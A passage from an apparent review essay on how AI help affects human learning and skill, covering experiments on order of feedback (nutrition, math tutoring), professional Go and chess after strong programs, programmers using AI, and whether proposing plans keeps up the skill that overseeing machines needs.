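On some of the facts, participants got only "Correct" or "Not quite" after choosing, which the researchers called minimal feedback. On others, they got the same ruling plus a one-sentence reason, which makes it an explained verdict. For the remaining facts, help came from a simulated AI called the Meal Assistant, and its form changed from one experiment to the next:

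- In experiment 1, with 251 people, participants saw the assistant's recommended meal and its reason before they chose.
- In experiment 2, with 268 people, they chose first, then saw the recommendation and reason, and could change their answer. This is a second opinion in human-first order.
- In experiment 3, with 221 people, they saw the assistant's reason before choosing, but no recommendation.

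The researchers measured learning by normalized change, which is the share of the possible improvement that a person achieved. When scores rise, the formula is

c = (post − pre) / (1 − pre)

where pre and post are the shares of correct answers before and after. Someone who goes from 50 to 60 percent gets (0.60 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.2, or a fifth of the available improvement. When scores fall, the drop is divided by the starting score instead, so the measure runs from −1 to 1.

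A positive normalized change doesn't by itself show that anyone learned. Each person saw eight facts spread over three kinds of help, so only two or three facts came with each kind. Suppose someone has a 70 percent chance of getting any question right and learns nothing. If they got one of two right at first, they have a 49 percent chance of getting both right later and only a 9 percent chance of getting neither. Across many people with the same 70 percent chance, whatever their first scores, normalized change would average about 0.1. The results are therefore better compared with those for minimal feedback, where the researchers expected almost no learning.

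| Help from the Meal Assistant | Decisions at the time | Learning | Learning from minimal feedback | Learning from an explained verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and reason, before the person chose | 0.341 | 0.206 | 0.189 | 0.325 |
| Answer and reason, after the person chose | 0.391 | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.354 |
| Reason only, before the person chose | 0.422 | 0.342 | 0.138 | 0.320 |

All three forms of AI help improved decisions at the time. The two kinds of feedback, which came too late to help with the current question, had corresponding scores between 0.11 and 0.18.

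The second row is evidence that deciding first is not enough for learning, although Gajos and Mamykina had expected people to learn from this design. These participants made a real attempt, and their initial choices were about as good as those of participants who got either kind of feedback. They then corrected many of their mistakes after seeing the assistant's answer. But when the same fact came up in another meal, they did no better than participants who had seen only "Correct" or "Not quite". The experiment could have missed a small benefit, but the difference it measured favored the participants who saw only that feedback.

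The third row counts equally against the idea that machine-first help is what harms learning. Participants there also got the assistant's help first, but it left the decision to them, and they learned about as much as participants did from an explained verdict. A repeat of the experiment with new participants gave the same pattern. The design was partly based on navigation research by Dey and colleagues, who found that people shown their position on a map without turn arrows found their way as well as people given arrows, and learned more about the area.

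### Why the second opinion taught so little

Gajos and Mamykina offer three explanations for why the second opinion failed. People may pay more attention to information from human experts than to the same information from an AI. They may read feedback on a task more carefully than optional extra information. Or they may accept or reject the recommended answer without combining the reason given for it with what they know.

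The source of the information is the least convincing of these, because participants in experiment 3 learned well from reasons given by the same Meal Assistant. Other research shows that people can learn from machine-written text. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people on four areas of mathematics. People who received ChatGPT's help gained 17 percent, compared with about 2 percent for those without help. ChatGPT's help produced larger gains than human tutors' help, but the difference was not statistically significant.

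The other two explanations fit together. Once the recommended meal is on the screen, a participant can answer the question with one click, without needing the reason. When only the reason is shown, the participant has to work out which meal it favours.

An explained verdict works differently because the answer is already settled when the reason appears. It may teach people by showing them that they were wrong. The instructions described the Meal Assistant as right "most of the time but not always", and participants didn't learn whether their answers to those questions were correct until the quiz was over. Someone who disagreed with the assistant therefore had to decide whether to trust it, and could switch to its answer without quite concluding that their own was wrong.

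This suggests the hypothesis that a critic builds skill when it explains its verdict on a person's attempt, but mostly just corrects the case at hand when it offers a second opinion instead. That would also explain why the few engineers in Anthropic's coding trial who had the assistant repair their own code learned very little.

The evidence doesn't fully support the hypothesis, because the ruling wasn't the only difference between the explained verdict and the second opinion. They also differed in their apparent source, their reliability and whether people could revise their answers. A cleaner experiment, which none of the studies here ran, would use one machine and the same one-sentence reasons throughout. Everyone would commit to an answer, then half would read a ruling on it and half would read the machine's answer.

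The nutrition experiments also have limits. The participants were lay people making decisions with no consequences, and experts with a patient in front of them might think harder about a second opinion. The assistant was always right, which makes it more striking that people didn't learn from it in the first two experiments. But it also makes the third design look better than it should, since a wrong reason could have taught people something false.

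The experiments don't measure retention, because people last encountered each fact minutes after the help. If the guidance hypothesis applies here, some of the advantage of explained verdicts could disappear later. People also learned only single facts that fit into a sentence, which is very different from learning to diagnose.

Withholding the answer may also suit some people better than others. In experiment 3 and its repeat, Gajos and Mamykina divided participants by how much they enjoy effortful thinking. Those who enjoy it more learned more than the rest from the reason alone (0.388 compared with 0.255). With explained verdicts, the groups did not differ significantly. A critic that serves a whole department might therefore do better with explained verdicts.

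People don't always learn from verdicts, though. The control students in the blood-bank trial learned little, perhaps because each verdict covered a whole case with many inferences, whereas each nutrition question required only one inference.

Giving a verdict is also difficult in practice because someone has to know the right answer. The nutrition researchers knew which meal had more fat, but a program reviewing a diagnosis usually has only its own estimate, so it overstates its certainty if it reports that the doctor is wrong. Analytical critics can partly avoid this problem because a rule such as the one about enzyme-treated cells holds whichever antibodies the patient has. A critic used at work can therefore often give a sound verdict on a step even when it can offer only a second opinion on the conclusion.

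### Explanations before and after an attempt

The nutrition experiments could not compare the same explained verdict before and after an attempt, because there is nothing to judge before an attempt. In *Math Education with Large Language Models*, Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) came closer to this comparison. They gave people high-school-level math practice problems, then tested everyone on new but similar problems without help.

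The experiment had about 1,200 participants and varied two things separately: whether people attempted each practice problem before or after seeing the correct answer, and whether they saw only the answer or also a language model's explanation of it. Jake Hofman, one of the researchers, said in a talk that people who tried first and got only the answer found out whether they were right and, if not, what the correct answer was. Comparing them with people who tried first and also saw the explanation shows what the explanation adds.

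The explanations improved test results. They helped most when people had tried the problem first, an advantage Hofman called substantial. The researchers were surprised that the explanations also seemed to help people who read them before trying. Kumar and colleagues found from participants' own accounts that people had adopted the strategies they were shown.

So order matters here, at least when a good explanation comes with the answer. This fits the explained-verdict hypothesis, because people who tried first got an authoritative answer to compare with their own.

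The type of task may also explain why the two sets of experiments differ. Someone who doesn't know whether avocados are fatty can only guess, and guessing gives them little practice. But in an algebra problem, they can get halfway, find where their method fails, and then look for that step in the explanation. Deciding first may therefore help more with skills that involve many steps, whatever form the reply takes. Diagnosis and planning both involve many steps, so the nutrition result may underestimate the benefit for them.

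The content of the explanations may also have mattered. For one practice problem, the standard version of GPT-4 gave a correct but rather obscure formula. A version the researchers had told to act like a human tutor suggested picking a number for the unknown quantity and working from there. The tutor-like explanations did slightly better, though Hofman called the evidence only suggestive.

In a second experiment, Kumar and colleagues gave people explanations with arithmetic errors and wrong final answers. People still learned more from these than from seeing only the correct answer, though less than from correct explanations. Presumably they picked up the method and ignored the arithmetic. This is mildly reassuring about critics that make small mistakes. A critic that explains a false principle could do much more damage, but the experiment doesn't seem to have tested that.

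All of these findings come from very brief training. In the first experiment, participants did only two practice problems, and their test did not measure retention, according to EdTech Evolved's *Research Roundup*, an education company's account of the experiment.

### A tutor that gives answers and one that gives hints

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) compared two kinds of machine help among nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school, over four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took a closed-book exam on very similar problems.

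The researchers randomly assigned classes to one of three groups for the practice period. The first group had only their notes and textbooks. The second could also use GPT Base, a GPT-4 chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT that gave answers on request. The third had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but was instructed to give hints and withhold the answer. GPT Tutor also had the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes.

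The table gives average scores out of 100. The score for each of the two AI groups is the average of the group without AI plus the researchers' adjusted difference.

| | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base (gives answers) | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor (gives hints) | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Students with GPT Base did 48 percent better than the control group in practice and 17 percent worse on the exam. Students with GPT Tutor scored more than twice as high as the control group in practice and about the same on the exam. The 95 percent interval for the exam difference runs from a loss of about 10 points to a loss of 1 for GPT Base, and from a loss of 3 to a gain of 2 for GPT Tutor.

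Neither tutor made students attempt a problem before asking for help, so students in both groups chose the order themselves. The tutors gave different kinds of help, and that difference apparently decided whether students lost ground. The hints only prevented a loss, however. Students improved by 36 points while using the tutor that gave hints, but had no measurable gain once it was taken away.

GPT Base was also often wrong. When the researchers asked it each practice problem ten times, it answered correctly only 51 percent of the time. Its mistakes could have misled students, so the comparison isn't purely between answers and hints. But Bastani and colleagues found that its reasoning errors on a practice problem did not significantly worsen the harm on the matching exam problem, though they found weak evidence that its arithmetic errors did. They concluded that students did worse mainly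 because they used it as a "crutch". If so, a more accurate model would not fix this, and students might copy from it even more readily.

Students who used GPT Base did not realize they had learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor believed they had done better on the exam than they would have without it.

A newer trial, *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026), tested a tutor that behaves much more like a critic, and measured learning after a week's delay. More than 6,000 middle-school students in and around Chattanooga, Tennessee, used the same practice software, which had videos, immediate feedback and worked solutions. Half the versions of the software also had an AI tutor that guided students through their mistakes without giving them the answer.

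Students who had the AI tutor were more likely to get their next attempt right after a mistake. They also spent about 1.6 minutes longer per question in the first exercise and completed about one question fewer. A week later, the benefit was small. Among students who had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on, those with the tutor scored about 3 percentage points higher on the first exercise they had practised. This difference was only marginally significant, and there was essentially no difference on the corresponding material they had not practised.

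The 3-point gain came against a demanding comparison, because the students without AI already got immediate feedback and worked solutions, which is something like an explained verdict. The trial therefore measures what a conversation about the mistake adds to that. The gain also came from a single practice session and was about as large as the effect of having practised the topic at all.

The rule about three correct answers in a row led to more attempts during practice and raised the share of students who managed three in a row in the first exercise by almost 29 percentage points. But by itself it produced no clear improvement on the test a week later.

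### The time it takes to think first

Deciding first also takes time, which many people who use these systems don't have. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to read a set of documents, some more trustworthy than others, and write an essay justifying a decision on a civic question. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes, with access to a chatbot for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it, or none of it.

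With 30 minutes, people who started without the chatbot wrote better essays than people who had it from the beginning. Those with early access also remembered less of the documents. With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays. The extra 20 minutes greatly helped people who began on their own and made little difference to the others.

Zhi and colleagues assessed people's essays and their memory of the documents, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone became a better or worse thinker. Participants also didn't have to commit to a decision before the chatbot appeared, so late access is only a loose version of human-first order. The reversal still matters for employers, because an organisation that tries both arrangements on a tight schedule may well conclude from the better-looking work that the machine should go first. If it orders staff to decide first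 without giving them time, it will probably get hurried guesses, which are a poor way to practise making decisions.

The logic-puzzle experiment described earlier gives some evidence on how long people should try. In the middle phase of *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, each request for help revealed the correct position of one object without explaining why. The researchers randomly assigned participants to have no AI, AI help that deducted a few of the points they earned, or AI help that deducted more.

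Nobody had help in the first and last phases. Between those phases, the group without AI improved by 1.95 correct placements a minute, the group with expensive help by 1.66, and the group with cheap help by 1.32. This order is consistent with easy answers displacing practice. But even the largest difference passed only a lenient test (one-sided, at the 10 percent level), so it could easily be chance.

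The researchers also measured "solo share", the fraction of time on each puzzle that a person worked before asking for help. Between two otherwise average people, the one who worked alone for an extra minute of the 20 available was predicted to be 1.5 percent more accurate and 2.5 percent faster in the last phase. After adjusting for initial ability, the researchers found no relation between the number of requests for help and improvement. This suggests that people can ask for plenty of help without much harm if they try properly first.

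But participants chose how long to try, and patient people may learn more anyway. The evidence for the link was also weak, with a 95 percent interval that barely excluded zero. Everyone saw the full solution after each puzzle, so even people who asked for bare answers got some correction. This makes it hard to tell what trying did by itself.

### Comments on how people use the machine

A machine could also comment on how a person uses it. Maier and colleagues tried this with 704 people practising fractions. After each problem, some participants saw a short message about how they had used the AI assistant, what that meant for their own practice, and what to watch for next. The researchers call this metacognitive feedback because it is about how people manage their own thinking.

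Other participants earned fewer points for a correct answer the more help they had asked for. Some got both the messages and the points scheme, some had the assistant with neither, and a control group had no AI. Everyone saw the correct solution after each practice problem, then took a six-question test alone.

| Practice condition | Average on the unaided test |
|---|---|
| No AI | 65% |
| AI assistant only | 62% |
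| AI with metacognitive feedback | 67% |
| AI with fewer points for using more help | 58% |
| AI with both | 64% |

The assistant alone did not significantly lower test scores, although the interval is wide enough to include a sizeable loss. One likely reason is that it gave guidance by default and a complete answer only when explicitly asked, which fewer than 40 percent of the assistant-only group ever did. In the similar fraction experiment by Liu and colleagues, most people with AI used it mainly to get answers, and they did worse afterwards without it.

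Participants who received the messages asked for complete answers less often and did better on the test than other AI users. The result is fragile because the p-value of 0.03 comes from a one-sided test, and the usual two-sided interval for the effect on test scores just includes zero. More importantly, people who got the messages did only about as well as the control group, which had no assistant. The messages may have prevented some harm from the assistant, but they did not make it better for learning than working without one.

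The points scheme got people to use the assistant less, so they did more of the work themselves, yet their test scores were no better than those of other AI users and may have been slightly worse. Maier and colleagues suggest that the scheme discouraged useful requests for guidance as well as harmful ones. If only practice mattered, the extra practice should have raised their scores. The intervals don't rule out a modest benefit, so this is only weak evidence that something else matters too, but it agrees with the nutrition experiments.

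### Order, reply and unaided results

On this evidence, it is worth having people decide before they see the machine's reply, but a designer who can change only one thing should probably start with what the machine says. Order made a clear difference in the mathematics experiment, where people who tried first then got a full explanation, but no visible difference in the nutrition experiments, where they got a second opinion. Students who could ask for help at any point kept up with the control group if the machine gave hints, but fell behind if it gave answers.

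The table leaves out the essay experiment, which had no later test of skill. "Person chooses" means people could ask for help before or after trying.

| Study | Who goes first | What the machine returns | Unaided result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gajos and Mamykina | Machine | Answer and reason | No better than minimal feedback |
| Gajos and Mamykina | Person | Second opinion with a reason | No better than minimal feedback |
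| Gajos and Mamykina | Person | Explained verdict | Better than minimal feedback |
| Gajos and Mamykina | Machine | Reason without an answer | Better than minimal feedback |
| Kumar and colleagues | Machine | Answer and explanation | Some gain over seeing only answers |
| Kumar and colleagues | Person | Answer and explanation | Largest gain over seeing only answers |
| Bastani and colleagues | Person chooses | Answers on request | 17 percent below no AI |
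| Bastani and colleagues | Person chooses | Hints | About the same as no AI |
| Oreopoulos and colleagues | Person | Guidance after mistakes | About 3 points above the same software without AI after a week, in the three-in-a-row version; marginal |
| *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* | Person chooses | Part of the answer, no reason | Smaller improvement than no AI when help was cheap; weak evidence |
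| Maier and colleagues | Person chooses | Guidance, with answers on explicit request | No significant difference from no AI |
| Maier and colleagues | Person chooses | The same, plus comments on how the person used it | About the same as no AI |

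## Does the effect last over years and among experienced workers?

Most of the experiments on order and feedback lasted a few hours at most, and few of the participants were experts at the task, which is normal for this field. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 trials in which an algorithm advised people on decisions. In the median trial, each person made 28 decisions, a number a busy doctor can make in a morning. Only 51 of the trials tested whether the effect changed as people kept using the algorithm.

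Board games provide the longest record of experts making their own decisions and then having a machine review them. Professional Go players choose every move of a match alone, because the rules ban computers, and review the game with a program afterwards. Each match therefore tests the unaided skill of people who have trained for years and are competing for prize money.

### Professional Go after AlphaGo

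In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to control territory. Until 2016, programs played it far worse than professionals. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Programs stronger than any human became freely available in 2017.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, used one of these programs, KataGo, to grade more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The grade compares a player's move with the one KataGo would have chosen:

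quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

A player scores 97 if their move gives a 52 percent chance of winning and KataGo's move would give 55 percent. Average move quality hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. The comparison adjusts for who was playing, so better newcomers replacing older players don't fully explain the rise.

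Shin and colleagues think the players improved partly by trying new moves. In each game, the researchers found the first move that created a sequence not played in any earlier game in their database. After 2016, this move came earlier in the game. Before the programs arrived, it was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves. Afterwards, other moves improved by 0.60 points and new ones by 1.11, so new moves were only about 0.09 points worse.

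This supports the title less than it seems to. New moves caught up with familiar ones but did not overtake them. The researchers graded the first 60 moves of each game, and only one of those was new, so better new moves can directly explain very little of the overall rise. Most of the rise came from professionals playing ordinary moves better.

In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) used a different program to grade the first 30 moves of 24,973 games from 2015 to 2019. Before the first superhuman program came out in February 2017, the average move left a player's chance of winning 2.47 percentage points lower than the grading program's best move would have. Afterwards, that gap shrank by 0.76 points, or about 31 percent. Errors that cut a player's chance of winning by at least 10 points became about a third less common.

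The improvement kept growing by about 0.12 points a quarter until the data ended, almost three years later. Professional players in the top tenth improved by up to 45 percent on this measure, compared with up to 49 percent for those near the bottom.

Choi and colleagues had no proper control group, because any player could download the programs, so they compared players who had probably used them more with those who had probably used them less. Players under 27 improved more than older players, and Chinese and Korean players improved more than Japanese players, who had taken less interest in AlphaGo. It is hard to think of another cause for the improvement, since the quality of play had been flat for decades and rose as soon as the programs came out.

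Match results give some reassurance that the players learned more than how to score well with the kind of program grading them, which may be all the surgical students learned on the simulator. Players under 27 won 53.1 percent of their games against older opponents before the programs came out and 58.5 percent afterwards. After adjusting for rank and other differences, the gain was a modest 2.4 percentage points, but the opponents had been studying with the programs too.

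### Reviewing a game and memorising answers

Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player in 2020, described in interviews how he trains. Players used to replay a game with their peers and argue about which moves had been mistakes. Now they play the game first, and a program then critiques it by showing the probability of winning after every move. If that probability drops from 60 to 40 percent, the move was an error.

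The program doesn't explain its verdicts, though, and in the nutrition experiments a verdict without an explanation taught people almost nothing. Professionals may be able to learn more from one, because they can try a different move, see how the program would answer it, and keep going until they understand what was wrong. A beginner who sees the same drop from 60 to 40 percent wouldn't know which moves to try first.

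But Shin Jin-seo also uses the program to look up suggested moves and to predict how opponents will open the game. Such machine-first study confounds the whole record. Players improved most in the opening, where memorising answers is most useful, and their moves matched the program's top choice more often than before. Nobody has data on how much time each player spent reviewing and how much memorising.

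Shin and colleagues tested whether memorising could explain all of the improvement. The improvement remained when they excluded the roughly 40 percent of moves that matched KataGo's. It also appeared in replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's line, which a memorised sequence wouldn't cover, and in moves 21 to 50, although 99 percent of games had reached a new sequence by move 21.

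The test that drops matching moves does not fully rule out memorisation, because these programs display several good moves and a player who had memorised the second-best would count as having disagreed with the machine. The result for moves 21 to 50 is stronger evidence, and it suggests that players had learned something general about the game. They could still have learned it by studying the program's answers first rather than by having it review their own moves, so the tests are evidence against rote memorisation but not against that kind of study.

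The Go record does show that years of heavy use, some of it machine-first, left experts better at working alone. But the conditions were unusually favorable. Players had to perform unaided in every match, and their income depended on it. Bilalić (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, points out that successful learning normally requires immediate feedback. A Go player can have every move graded the same evening. A doctor who approves a machine's treatment plans has no equivalent test of unaided skill and may never find out which plans were wrong.

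The record also doesn't show whether the players would keep any improvement without the programs, because no one took the programs away for a year and then tested the players.

AI may also have reduced diversity in Go. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, studied matches from 2003 to 2021 and concluded that it had done so while advancing knowledge. This fits Irandoust's warning that critics with their own solution can make people's work more like the machine's. The loss of diversity may be acceptable in Go, where the machine's moves are better, but it would be more worrying in a field with several good solutions and a fallible machine.

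### Chess computers as opponents

Chess computers went on sale in Western Europe in 1977, but Soviet players did not get access until about 1989 because, according to INSEAD Knowledge, the country was short of microchips. In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) used this gap to estimate how the machines affected players, drawing on data from over 20,000 players and more than 500,000 tournament games.

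Yao estimates that the machines raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. Under the usual Elo formula, an 11-point lead over a former equal raises a player's expected score from 50 to 51.6 percent. If the gain built up for five years, the expected score would be about 58 percent. The gains went mostly to lower-rated players, and players at world-champion level did not improve.

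These computers answered each move with a single move of their own and did not comment on the player's. But a player who has one at home can play far more games, and has to come up with a move at every turn. The result is therefore good evidence that practice at proposing moves builds skill over years, even with little or no critique.

Gaessler and Piezunka also found that players who trained with computers did not learn to exploit typical human mistakes, because the computers didn't make them. Their INSEAD Knowledge article, *How AI Can Improve Human Performance*, recommends combining machine training with practice against people.

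### Programmers who practise with AI and compete without it

Both games kept training strictly separate from competition. Programming contests can show what happens when that separation is weaker. On the website Codeforces, anyone can practise and enter rated contests, and nothing stops them from using AI. At the finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), university teams of three compete in person, under supervision and without AI. Yao linked people's practice records from 2018 to 2025 to their results in both settings.

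Yao uses the term "substitute mode" for AI use that replaces practice. In the complement mode, the learner still does the work while the AI explains, hints or checks. A machine critic belongs in the complement mode.

The records don't show who used AI, so Yao looked for signs of it. A programmer who pastes in generated code should solve more problems on the first attempt, need fewer attempts per problem, and make fewer quick retries after a failure. Yao combined these signs into a score, the "AI-prompt signature". The score can't reliably distinguish generating code with AI from using AI as a critic, because someone who writes a solution alone and has an AI check it before submitting would show much the same signs.

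The table shows how much more or less people's Codeforces ratings rose for each additional unit of the signature, with standard errors in brackets. "Contest entrants" are people who appeared in the ICPC finals or in a similar contest for school students.

| First rated contest | Other users | Contest entrants |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2018 | −4 (4) | −3 (6) |
| 2019 to June 2021 | −11 (3) | 0 (5) |
| June 2021 to 2024 | −23 (6) | +14 (17) |

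People who had trained before AI coding tools existed showed no clear loss. Outside the contests that ban AI, but not within them, the shortfall was largest among people who started after GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, became available in June 2021. Across all the other users, a signature one standard deviation stronger was associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, while the average gain for the whole sample was about 300 points. Yao uses "erosion" to mean slower growth, so the effect is a mild form of never-skilling rather than deskilling.

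At the ICPC finals, the relationship was reversed. Among people who had started in the AI era, those whose practice had shifted further towards the signature were on teams that solved slightly more problems. A shift of one standard deviation was associated with about 0.12 more problems solved (p = 0.055), compared with an average score of 4.8. The sample included only 67 people, and each person's score depended partly on two teammates.

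Yao attributes this to selection. To reach the finals, contestants had to pass qualifying rounds that also ban AI, and most who had let AI do their practice would have failed. The finalists do well, but their success can't show how AI practice affects an average programmer.

Selection also affects the practice data, because contest entrants stopped practising on the site more often than other users. When Yao included less active people, a stronger signature was also associated with smaller gains among the entrants. It is also doubtful that the signature measures AI use. Practice styles did not change abruptly when Copilot or ChatGPT came out, and the difference between early and late starters was greatest on fairly hard problems, where AI should have been least helpful.

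The study weakly supports the idea that AI slows learners down more than it harms people who already have the skill. But the veterans may have used AI less.

### Why experts get fewer lessons from a critic

Even a critic that teaches well has less to teach each year, because people make fewer mistakes as they improve. The numbers below are invented for illustration. Suppose a doctor handles 200 cases a year, and the critic comments on every mistaken plan but also wrongly objects to 5 percent of the sound ones.

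| In one year | Beginner | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Plans proposed | 200 | 200 |
| Share of plans with a mistake | 20% | 2% |
| Useful comments, at most | 40 | 4 |
| False alarms | 8 | about 10 |
| Share of comments that are wrong | 17% | about 70% |

The beginner gets up to 40 lessons a year and the expert four. If those four were spread evenly over 20 principles, each principle would come up about once every five years, which is too infrequent for the expert to remember it well. An expert's remaining mistakes are also more likely to be slips than gaps in knowledge, so the doctor would already know what some of the four comments explain.

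False alarms make this worse. The critic is equally accurate for both doctors, but five out of six of its comments to the beginner are right, while most of its comments to the expert are wrong. It is fairly reasonable for the expert to start ignoring the critic, but they will then miss the four comments that matter.

The number of plans proposed is the row that doesn't change. If experts who work with a critic keep their skill, it is probably because they still plan 200 cases a year, not because they receive four comments. With a machine-first aid, they would no longer plan those 200 cases themselves. This is an inference, since no study has measured it in people who use critics. Practice alone also doesn't guarantee good decisions, since the Maryland doctors prescribed antibiotics badly without the program.

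The arithmetic depends on experts being nearly as good as the critic, which isn't true in Go. About 60 percent of professional moves differed from KataGo's choice, so top players still have many moves to review. The history of chess and Go fits this. Chess computers helped players who were weaker than the machines. Crazy Stone, a 2015 Go program far weaker than professionals, had no detectable effect on their play, according to Choi and colleagues. The programs released in 2017 were stronger than any human, and players at every level improved.

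Experts can apparently keep learning from a machine critic as long as it contains knowledge they lack. Many medical critics check plans against published guidelines that experienced doctors already know, so these doctors will soon have nothing left to learn from them.

### When help gets in an expert's way

Guidance that helps novices can hold experts back, because experts have to read it and reconcile it with what they already know. Psychologists who study teaching call this the expertise reversal effect. For example, a step-by-step explanation of why beta blockers are risky in asthma is useful to a student, but it slows down a lung specialist who already knows the reasons.

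Yao summarises two experiments that fit this pattern. In Chen and Chan's experiment, a language model that drafted advertisements made experts' ads worse, while a model that commented on people's own drafts improved the work of non-experts. In Hou and colleagues' experiment, AI that carried out a design task helped only novices and slowed experts down. These results are about performance with AI assistance, so they don't show whether anyone's skill changed.

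In another experiment summarised by Yao, Autor and colleagues gave practising patent lawyers an AI drafting tool for three months, then set them a task without it. The senior lawyers outperformed the control group. The junior lawyers did not on average, but more of them did either very well or very badly than in the control group.

Experts may gain little from help that repeats what they know, but absorb new information more easily because they can see where it fits. Some of the junior lawyers may have learned from the tool's drafts while others used them without learning. That would explain why their scores varied widely, and it is roughly how Autor and colleagues interpret the result.

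Evidence from ordinary workplaces is thin and mixed. When an AI assistant at a call centre went down, workers who had been using it still handled chats faster than before they had it. That looks like lasting learning, though they had also gained experience in the meantime. But staff in hospital emergency departments improved more slowly with experience after the departments introduced an algorithmic recommendation tool.

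### Four effects a long trial has to separate

A trial that ran for years could settle much of this, but only if it measured the right things. Wang and Baiocchi define four effects, which compare people who are at the same point in time but have different histories with the system. Suppose that after two years, doctors choose the right treatment at these invented rates:

- 60% if they have never had the system
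- 75% if they are using it for the first time today
- 70% if they have had it all along
- 55% if they had it until yesterday and have just lost it

The immediate effect is the change in performance when a newcomer gets the system (75 − 60 = +15 points). The habituation effect is the change after long use, while people still have the system (70 − 75 = −5 points), perhaps because they have stopped questioning it or started ignoring it. Together these make up the global effect of +10 points. The skilling effect compares people who have just lost the system with people who never had it (55 − 60 = −5 points). A negative skilling effect can mean deskilling or never-skilling. A trial that gives the system to half the doctors and compares the two halves will find only the global effect of +10 points.

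Some researchers instead turn the system on and off at random from case to case. This makes good use of a small number of doctors, but the effects of using the system may carry over into later cases without it, as in the reminder trial that used the same doctors for both groups of patients. Wang and Baiocchi show that such carry-over biases the estimated benefit.

One recommended design is called a stepped double wedge. Some people always have the system, some never do, some start using it at different dates, and some stop at different dates. Researchers can then estimate all four effects at each point.

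The design requires a larger trial. In simulations where people gradually came to defer to the algorithm, it estimated the average global effect more accurately than case-by-case switching once there were about 175 participants if past use had a strong influence, or about 3,700 if the influence was weak. But case-by-case switching cannot isolate the skilling effect without extra assumptions, so anyone interested in skill may have to run the larger trial.

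### A trial for a critic

Wang and Baiocchi were writing about algorithms that recommend a decision. To test a critic, it would make sense to compare three groups of hospital departments over about three years. The first group would work as usual. In the second, doctors would write their own plans before a critic commented on them. In the third, the same underlying model would show doctors its plan first. Assigning whole departments to each group would limit how much colleagues with different systems influenced each other.

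Comparing the usual group with the machine-first group would show the effect of lost practice. Comparing the critic group with the usual group would show the effect of the comments, combined with any carelessness from knowing that a check is coming. By the arithmetic above, veterans in the critic and usual groups should end up close together, with those in the machine-first group behind both. Trainees in the critic group should end up ahead of other trainees if critics teach them.

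Every six months, all the doctors would take a test of 40 matched cases without machine help. Each time, some departments would also lose their system and keep working without it. A dip in performance that passed within weeks would suggest a habit of waiting for the machine, while one that lasted a year would suggest lost skill. The test should include problems that the critic never comments on, because narrow feedback changed other parts of the surgical students' technique.

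Suppose doctors get 80 percent of the test cases right on average, and their true ability varies with a standard deviation of 8 points. By a rough calculation, researchers would need about 65 doctors in each group they compare to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point difference. They would need more than that because doctors in the same department resemble each other, and they would need groups of that size for both veterans and trainees. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial had 13 doctors in total.

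Some hospitals may object to withdrawing a critic that catches dangerous errors. The researchers could leave on a few alarms for mistakes that could kill a patient, and do so for everyone, including the departments that work as usual. These alarms should go off rarely enough to have little effect on the results.

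## Does proposing keep up the skill that oversight needs?

A doctor who can still plan a treatment alone after three years with a critic has kept a valuable skill. Overseeing a machine takes a slightly different one, which is noticing that somebody else's plan is bad. People who want humans to propose and machines to review often assume that the first skill keeps up the second. Their argument goes like this:

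1. People who oversee a machine have to judge whether its output is good enough to use.
2. Judging the output takes skill in the subject, not just familiarity with the machine.
3. People lose that skill, or never acquire it, if they don't practise.
4. Proposing solutions gives them the practice.

Each step is plausible, but the argument works only if practice at making plans also improves people's judgement of plans they didn't make. There is less evidence for this than one might expect.

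### What an overseer has to know

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that when a computer takes over the controls of an industrial plant, the operators still have to check that it is working properly and step in when it isn't. Both jobs require knowledge of how the plant behaves, and Bainbridge argued that people build this knowledge only by using it and finding out whether they were right. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute, because people who never apply what they are taught will probably understand or remember little of it.

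Many operators at the time had run their plants by hand before the computers arrived. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were "riding on their skills", and that later generations would not have those skills.

Software engineers describe something similar. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about working with Claude and interviewed 53 of them. The company describes a "paradox of supervision", in which people have to supervise Claude to use it well, but supervising it takes the coding skills that heavy use may wear down. One senior engineer mainly used Claude where they already knew what the answer should look like, and had learned to recognise a good answer by writing software the hard way. A security engineer described a proposal from Claude that was clever but dangerous, and said that only someone with experience would have spotted the danger.

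These are the opinions of staff who were not anonymous and may have had stronger views than colleagues who didn't respond. Nobody tested whether the respondents had become worse at reading code.

People can sometimes judge work that they couldn't produce themselves. A person who can't write a sorting program can still run one and see whether the list comes out in order. A treatment plan is harder to judge, because its faults may not show until the patient has been harmed. Anthropic's staff preferred to delegate work to AI when they could easily check the results.

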